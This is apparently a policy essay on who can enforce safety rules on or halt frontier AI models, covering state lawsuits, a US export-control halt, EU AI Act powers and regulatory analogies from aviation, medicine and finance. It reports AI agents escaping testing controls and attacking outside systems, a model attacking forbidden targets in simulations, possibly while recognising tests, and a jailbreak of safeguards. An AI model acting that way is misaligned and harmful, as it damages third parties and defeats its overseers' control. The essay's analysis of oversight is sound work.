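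New York's attorney general, Letitia James, brings the lawsuits. On 17 November 2026 she announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. It appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The unit was still hiring lawyers in late November. Its other concerns include privacy, digital scams and chatbot safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

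The unit will need informants, because outsiders rarely see whether a company followed its own procedures. In September James asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* notes that she also named laws she can already use, including the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. A specialist unit with inside sources makes a violation more likely to lead to a case, but it doesn't change the maximum fine.

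### When a broken promise is a deceptive practice

A government can also treat a broken safety promise as false advertising. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the states have similar laws. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that the claim mattered to their choices. If a developer advertises that it tests every model in a sealed environment but knows that the environment leaks, the FTC could bring a case without an AI-specific law.

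The commission generally can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. It obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. State laws often allow penalties without a prior order.

States have already used this approach against AI companies. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over harm to ChatGPT users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. The attorney general wants the court to forbid the alleged practices and hold Altman personally liable.

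Safety frameworks fit this kind of law less well than advertisements do. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did in February, hasn't obviously deceived anyone. Many framework commitments are too vague to be false. A judge may also doubt that ordinary users chose ChatGPT because of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Hugging Face took no part in OpenAI's tests, so its injury didn't come from believing anything OpenAI had said.

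SB 53 indirectly helps with deception claims by requiring large developers to publish a framework and describe their risk assessments. Without that requirement, a developer worried about such claims would be tempted to promise nothing. Each document gives an attorney general more statements to compare with what the company did.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his suit in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these allegations.

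The state makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a *public nuisance*, a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. This claim doesn't require the state to show that anybody relied on OpenAI's promises, which avoids the problem of the bystanders.

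Bonta says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these were confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a further allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape before the attack while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. Part of this is supported by OpenAI's technical report, which describes an alert on 27 June that staff did not act on. Whether OpenAI's assurances were deceptive will depend on what it said publicly, when, and what the people responsible knew.

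Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The order would require the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant and has named two OpenAI entities so far.

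The total penalty depends far more on how the court counts violations than on the amount for each one. If it counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer the same way, the total would be $5 billion.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem all the big AI developers have found. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he lists what OpenAI has done since July, including strengthening its safeguards and publishing technical and independent reports, and says the company will keep working with Bonta's office.

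Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into other companies' systems. That doesn't excuse OpenAI if it misled the public about its own tests, but Pusateri's complaint raises a real problem. Bonta's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and a rival that investigated less carefully or disclosed less would have given him less evidence. If candid companies are the easiest to sue, the others will learn to be less candid. Subpoenas reduce this problem, and Bonta's office served one on OpenAI in October, but they can't obtain records that a company never made.

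The state brought neither of its two claims under SB 53. The first could still rely on an SB 53 violation, because the state can use a violation of another law to show that a business practice was "unlawful". But none of the press accounts cited here mentions SB 53 as a ground for the suit, even though the act's opening findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among legislators' concerns.

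Bonta had good practical reasons not to build the case on SB 53. He would have to identify a duty under the act that OpenAI had broken, such as a particular commitment in its framework, because careless testing is not a violation in itself. If he won, he could get a fine but no order to fix the testing. Legislators expected him to have other options, since they wrote into SB 53 that it does not limit remedies under existing law. Still, his use of a general business law and the old law of nuisance suggests that SB 53 gives California's attorney general little power to change how a frontier developer tests its models.

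### When does a fine deter?

Suppose a developer finds that its new model doesn't meet its own framework, and that putting this right would delay the release by 30 days. Suppose also that each day on sale is worth $10 million. Then the gain from going ahead, *G*, is $300 million. If the fine is *F* and the probability that the developer has to pay it is *q*, its expected cost is *q* × *F*. A company that cares only about money will wait only if

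*q* × *F* ≥ *G*.

The table applies this to several fines. The gain and the $40 billion revenue figure are illustrative, and each row assumes a single violation.

| Fine (*F*) | Where the figure comes from | Probability (*q*) needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | SB 53; a first violation of the RAISE Act | None is high enough; a certain fine is 0.3 per cent of the gain |
| $3 million | A later violation of the RAISE Act | None is high enough; a certain fine is 1 per cent of the gain |
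| $30 million | A later violation of the RAISE Act as first passed | None is high enough; a certain fine is 10 per cent of the gain |
| $1.2 billion | 3 per cent of $40 billion in yearly revenue, the percentage that European law sets as a maximum | 25 per cent |

At $10 million a day, the developer earns back a $1 million fine in 2.4 hours. Some customers would buy a month later, so waiting might cost the developer only a tenth of the $300 million, but that is still 30 times the fine.

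The larger fine deters less because the developer pays it late. If the company pays $1.2 billion after five years of litigation, and could earn 10 per cent a year on the money meanwhile, the fine costs it about $745 million in today's terms. The probability of a fine needed to deter it then rises from 25 to about 40 per cent.

That probability also depends heavily on one official in each state. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the state has a large stake in the industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI-related venture capital in California reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but his successors might not do the same.

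The calculation leaves out several deterrents. Customers and engineers may leave a company that a court has found to have broken its safety rules. Investors can sue a company with public shareholders, as Anthropic now has, for misstating its risks. Many managers also obey the law without working out what a violation would cost, which is probably the best reason to think that even a $1 million fine will have some effect.

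Private lawsuits could add much more. The RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue over a violation, but both acts leave other legal claims intact. If a developer's agents damaged another company's systems, that company could still sue for its losses, and the developer's failure to follow its own framework might help prove carelessness. Such suits work best when an identifiable victim can prove losses. They deter less when a developer takes a risk and nothing goes wrong, and they may fail altogether in a catastrophe, when the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

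Repeated violations multiply the fine, but neither act specifies how to count a breach that continues for a month. If each day counted as a separate violation, SB 53's maximum for 30 days would be $30 million, still a tenth of the gain. New York's would be $88 million, with $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 29.

A court order, unlike a fine, reduces the developer's gain. If a judge halted sales after three days, the developer would have earned $30 million instead of $300 million, and a 2.5 per cent chance of the $1.2 billion fine would deter it. But the order would have to come quickly. Bonta filed his suit four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had released Astra in the meantime.

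## Who can order a model stopped today?

The US Commerce Department can make an American developer cut off access to a model within hours, and in June 2026 it did this to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It used export controls, which are meant to prevent foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to order a model stopped. Legislators wrote that power specifically for AI models, but it covers only those on the European market. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some of the most capable models before release but can't stop any of them.

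| Authority | Legal basis | What it can halt | How fast | Has it used the power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Export controls, most likely under a 2018 act | Release, and internal use by foreign staff; training only indirectly | Hours | Yes, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| White House | None; it makes requests | Release, if the developer agrees | Days | It made such a request about GPT-5.6 in June 2026 |
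| European Commission | The EU's AI Act | Release in the EU | Normally weeks at least | No account credits it with any of the 2026 halts |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Nothing | – | It has no such power |
| Courts | Injunctions, if someone has a valid claim | Training, internal use or release | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | California's suit against OpenAI is pending |
| Company boards | Company law and the company's own charter | Training, internal use and release | Hours | Companies halted work several times in 2026, but the boards' part in this is unclear |

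Of the outside authorities in the table, only a court has a clear power to halt training, although most of the 2026 incidents happened in training or testing.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

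At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The order did not apply to Anthropic's older models, and the company's description of it mentions no ban on training new ones.

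The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Export law also treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as a "deemed export", so an export order could apply to a foreign engineer in Anthropic's own offices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

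The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government believed this jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of Mythos.

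Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The Atlantic Council reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

This is a strong answer to the evidence in Amazon's report. It is weaker as a criticism of what officials did on 12 June, because a trick that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and finding out takes time. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, called the order "a last resort" that followed hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Officials had apparently asked for something milder first, though it isn't clear from the quotation what.

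The restrictions ended through private negotiation. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for some American organisations. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. By Anthropic's account, researchers from CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

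On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick said in the letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos stayed restricted to approved American organisations.

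The order lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but customers went without Fable for 19 days because public access returned on 1 July. Cyber Security News gives the first figure and the Atlantic Council the second.

Under self-certification, a developer has rules and tests, but nobody outside can give it an order. In the Fable case, the government gave an order based on another company's test, without any published rule, and the developer complied the same evening.

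### A voluntary review before release

The government was already preparing a gentler procedure. On 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directed agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have reached that level. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

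The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The final text says that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

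The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several gaps in a voluntary review: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

On 25 June, while Fable was still switched off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied and began a preview on 26 June with about 20 approved companies. CAISI ran more tests, officials cleared the model on 7 July, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

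OpenAI wrote that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected more narrowly, saying that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

No law obliged OpenAI to agree, but the Commerce Department had just switched off the best model of its rival Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls that action an "implicit threat" to every future frontier model. OpenAI's explanation supports this reading. It said it had accepted the limit as "the strongest path to broader availability", which makes most sense if it thought the government could otherwise block a broader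 release.

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, and the leading developers agreed to it at a White House meeting with the government on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the public did not get to see it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework itself isn't, but an official told The Next Web that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

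Sources who had attended briefings told Axios that the framework covers only closed models and doesn't clearly define "state of the art", one of its criteria (Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A government can tell a company to switch off a closed model after release, as it did with Fable, but it can't recover published weights. A review before release is therefore more useful for an open model than for a closed one.

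### Secret criteria, real danger

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, argues that the United States now has a licensing system whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. The author was too pessimistic in expecting officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard, since the government cleared Fable and GPT-5.6 before the framework was finished. But neither clearance came with a public rule that a developer could apply to its next model.

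That uncertainty is expensive because a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Even a delay of a few weeks can cost it a large share of its planned income.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Earlier in 2026 the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting the designation in court when Commerce restricted its models. Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. Outsiders can't check whether the dispute influenced the restriction because they have never seen the criteria. TechCentral reports that the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the export-control order had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any inconvenient company.

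Defenders of the government can reply that the security concern was real, and several of the government's critics agree. A former White House official, writing in Hyperdimensional, calls the concerns serious and says he raised them while he worked there. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, concedes that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses.

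De Mooy also has a good answer to the case for secrecy. For decades, export rules have included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. There is a strong reason to hide the test questions for AI models, because developers could train on them, but that reason doesn't apply to a plain description of the abilities that trigger a review.

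The review also covered only part of the concern. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 Sol on 7 July, and by 11 July it was taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack came from OpenAI's own cyber tests, which ran with many safeguards switched off, so checking the version meant for customers would not have prevented it.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, authority over *general-purpose models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers' duties under this part of the act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

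The act's strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Commission can start by demanding documents and information under Article 91. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the developer to provide access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

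Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. The Commission can also require a developer to comply with its duties or, after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. The article uses the word "request", but Article 101 allows a fine for refusing of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that supplies misleading information or denies the Commission access to a model.

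This procedure is fairer but slower than the one Anthropic faced in June. A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure, although the Commission can shorten this period in urgent cases. An evaluation could add weeks or months. If the developer still refuses to withdraw the model, the Commission's main remedy is the fine, which the developer can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

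The power is also limited to Europe, so a developer that withdraws a model there can keep selling it elsewhere. It applies only to models that reach the market. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so the Commission would have had nothing to withdraw.

The EU's *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the act's requirements and show the Commission how it does so. The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

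A signatory to the Code writes a safety framework, decides what level of risk is acceptable, and commits to proceed with a model only if the risk is within that level. It must normally send the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning by the time it puts the model on the market, but it doesn't need the office's approval. The Code therefore keeps self-certification, but the company's reasoning goes to an authority that can demand more evidence and then act on it. California's emergency office receives summaries but has no such powers.

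The Code also sets an earlier deadline for reporting incidents. A signatory should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI would arguably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face to the Commission, though SB 53 may not have required a report. The attack came three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone for missing the deadline.

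The Commission is not reported to have ordered any of the 2026 halts. It may have used its lesser powers without announcing it, since the act doesn't require it to publicise a demand for information. Its enforcement powers were only four months old in early December, so the lack of visible orders is weak evidence of how willing it will be to use them.

### Testing without power

The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government's technology department, tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off and reported the results on 28 September. The tests were simulations in which some targets were outside the assignment. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra attacked those forbidden targets without being asked, using a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches a target through software that the target relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same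 in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

In OpenAI's honeypot test, by contrast, Sol had often attacked the planted targets and Astra never had. The difference in tasks could explain this. Astra may also have recognised the institute's test as a simulation and treated every target in it as permitted. Or OpenAI's training after the July attack may have taught Astra to avoid one kind of temptation without making it more careful in general. The published percentages don't show which explanation is right, but the institute's result makes the honeypot score much less reassuring.

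OpenAI started rolling out Astra on 3 September, 25 days before the institute reported. The institute may well have warned OpenAI privately before the launch, but customers didn't have the figures when they decided whether to give the model access to their systems.

Even if the institute had found something much worse, it could not have required OpenAI to delay the launch, strengthen the safeguards or hand over the model for testing. It has no statutory powers and relies on developers' cooperation, which most were slow to give after the Bletchley summit. A company that dislikes its findings can refuse to share the next model, so the institute has a reason to be careful about how it criticises.

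CAISI is in a similar position in the United States. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It has no authority to restrict them, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which can use export controls, so it can readily pass a worrying result to officials there who can act on it. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to a shutdown.

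### Courts and company boards

A judge can order a developer to stop training, using or selling a model, but only if someone brings a claim that justifies the order. In an American federal court, a plaintiff who shows that serious harm is imminent can get a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes within hours. That is much harder to show when the model hasn't yet hurt anyone. California has asked for a court order in its suit over OpenAI's testing, and the court hasn't yet ruled.

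Courts can also undo a halt. In June, Just Security argued that judges would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme for AI models if no statute authorized it. An export-control order is harder to challenge because a statute probably does authorize it, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no judge decided whether the order against Fable was lawful.

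On paper, a company's board has the broadest power, since it can tell management to stop anything. OpenAI told the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 that its Safety and Security Committee, part of its non-profit's board, would be able to halt a release. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors, but the board usually learns of a decision on a model only after it is made.

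Directors still need staff and investors to cooperate. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back and replace most of the directors.

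## When does self-certification work in other industries?

In Europe, a toaster manufacturer can test its own product, declare it safe and sell it without outside approval, and toasters rarely hurt people. Defenders of self-certification for AI models can cite that record, along with arguments specific to AI.

### The case for trusting developers

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. For example, OpenAI's staff knew to distrust Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which an official with a checklist might have accepted, and they built a new version of the test.

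This is a good reason to have developers run the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide what the results mean. Drug companies know their drugs better than any regulator does, and they run most of the trials, but they don't approve the drugs. Experts also change employers. Three people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, which appeared in November 2026, have since moved. One writer joined California's Office of Emergency Services, where developers send their incident reports, another writer went to Anthropic, and an adviser went to OpenAI. Governments can hire such people, though they compete with much richer employers.

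A second worry is that legislators who act early will write the wrong standard into law. This worry is reasonable, because if a legislature had required Anthropic's sixfold safety margin in 2023, every developer might still be calculating it, long after Anthropic gave it up. But waiting also has risks, and the Carnegie report calls the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma". SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that can inform later rules, an approach that goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

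But a power to stop a model doesn't require anyone to choose the right benchmark in advance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the government might learn of an imminent catastrophe through the very disclosures SB 53 requires, and would then need legal authority to act fast, which SB 53 doesn't provide. The Carnegie report also accepts that the act should not be the last word. Gathering evidence first is sound as long as the mistakes we learn from are small.

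Private standards are also quick to change. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praises this flexibility in its comment on the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary document from the White House and several leading AI companies. The companies promise to set up internal controls, give a team the authority to run them, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The government doesn't license the auditors, so the companies can choose any auditor. Cato argues that these checks could reveal a faulty process before anyone gets hurt, and that after an accident they would help a court tell recklessness from an honest blind spot. It also thinks the promises have some force because the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking them.

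Anthropic has amended its policy several times within a few months, which no legislature could have done. But it dropped its pledge to pause just as easily, and the commission would struggle to treat an openly withdrawn promise as deception. Cato itself asks what would happen if a new developer that never signed the commitment ignored it, and who decides whether a company's controls are "robust".

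Cato also worries that officials will abuse a power to stop models. It mentions the export controls on Fable and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and fears sanctions that need little justification.

The remedy, though, is a statute that limits the government's power to stop a model, with published grounds and a right of appeal. It would restrain officials more than self-certification, which did nothing to restrain them in June. Cato itself complains that the Joint Commitment lists the companies' duties but leaves the government's powers undefined.

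### Who tests, who pays and who can stop

All four arguments apply to some degree in other industries, which have settled on quite different arrangements.

| Industry | Who tests | Who pays | Who can stop a sale or activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products in the EU | The maker; an outside body for riskier products | The maker | National authorities, which can order a withdrawal or recall |
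| Aircraft in the US | The manufacturer, partly through employees who act for the regulator | The manufacturer | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground a fleet |
| Medicines in the US | The drug company; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the data | The drug company, which also pays fees to the FDA | The FDA, which must approve a drug before sale and can halt trials |
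| Stockbrokers in the US | The firms' own compliance staff; FINRA examines them | The firms, through fees to FINRA | FINRA, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

The company pays in every row, so payment alone can't explain why some systems fail. It matters more whether the company can choose its examiner, and whether someone else can act on what the examiner finds.

### Toys and breast implants

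Under European toy law, a toymaker may certify its own product if it follows published European standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. If no such standard exists, or the maker departs from it, an outside laboratory must examine a sample. A new kind of toy, with risks that nobody yet knows how to measure, therefore gets more outside scrutiny than a familiar one. In frontier AI, by contrast, the lack of agreed tests is treated as a reason to leave the judgement with the developer.

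National authorities back up the toymaker's self-certification by buying products, testing them and ordering dangerous ones off the market. They posted more than 4,000 alerts on the EU's shared warning system in 2024. Many unsafe goods evidently reach the shops with a declaration of safety, but the authorities can remove them, and one unsafe toy usually harms few people before it is removed.

Hiring an outside certifier doesn't guarantee safety either. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier it paid, approved its quality system. The company knew when the certifier would visit and hid the evidence beforehand. After surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010 and took the implants off the market, by which time several hundred thousand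 women had them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's engineers check much of Boeing's work on the government's behalf. Under a programme the FAA created in 2005, a manufacturer can appoint its own employees to determine whether a design meets the rules. The FAA decides how much to delegate and issues the final certificate. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

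Delegating certification to manufacturers is compatible with an excellent safety record. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US passenger airliner accident killed more than one person. The FAA could never employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and the people who design a wing are well placed to know where it might fail.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. During development Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it act at lower speeds, though it still relied on one sensor at a time. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. (A jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial.) The FAA approved a flight manual that didn't mention MCAS.

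In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed and killed 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already sent pilots emergency instructions, and it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators did so the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, kept the MAX grounded for 20 months, and took back from Boeing the job of certifying each new MAX as fit to fly.

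Before the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing, which employed the FAA's delegates, had information that the FAA lacked. After the crash, the FAA had an estimate of the risk and full legal power to ground the fleet, but it waited. OpenAI's staff made a similar decision in June 2026, when they had an alert about their agents and let the run continue. An outside authority can make the same mistake as a developer, but other aviation authorities could ground the MAX without waiting for the FAA, and two of the largest did.

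### Medicines

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without testing whether its solvent was poisonous. More than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to seize it. California's suit against OpenAI uses a similar workaround, since it depends partly on what the company told the public.

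Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. But an application took effect automatically after a set period unless the agency objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which kept the drug off the American market. It harmed some 10,000 babies elsewhere. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could go on sale, and required companies to provide evidence that the drug worked.

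Drug companies still design, run and pay for most trials. The FDA can inspect the trial sites and reanalyse the data, and it can impose a *clinical hold*, which stops a trial long before the drug could go on sale. AI law has no close equivalent for training or internal testing. A full application cost more than $4 million in fees in 2025. These fees fund much of the FDA's work, but a company that dislikes the agency's decision can't pay a more lenient regulator instead.

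Approval delays useful products and can still let dangerous ones through. A standard review takes about ten months after the FDA accepts the application, and patients who need the drug have to wait. A frontier model can lose most of its commercial lead in less time than that. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and millions of people had taken it by the time its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

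### Brokers who regulate brokers

FINRA, the model for one proposed AI standards body, is a private organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally can't avoid its rules by declining to join, because membership is mandatory for them. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine them or bar people from the industry. It can draw on the industry's knowledge and money. The SEC, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

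FINRA's record includes serious failures. Between 2003 and 2005, its predecessor received credible warnings from at least five sources that certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's firm might be fraudulent, according to a review that FINRA commissioned. Staff doubted that they had jurisdiction over the certificates, which an offshore bank had issued. The SEC was also too slow to act. Its inspector general later found that SEC examiners had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997, but the agency did not sue until 2009, by which time investors had put in about $7 billion.

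US law also limits how much power a private body can have to stop a company. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. An AI body set up like FINRA would presumably need a government agency to quickly confirm its most drastic orders.

### What honest auditors changed in Gujarat

Case histories can't show whether a different arrangement would have done better. Two experiments on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat provide better evidence, because researchers randomly assigned plants to different arrangements.

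Gujarat requires high-polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. The rules looked strict on paper, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, assigning 233 to the new system and leaving 240 under the old one.

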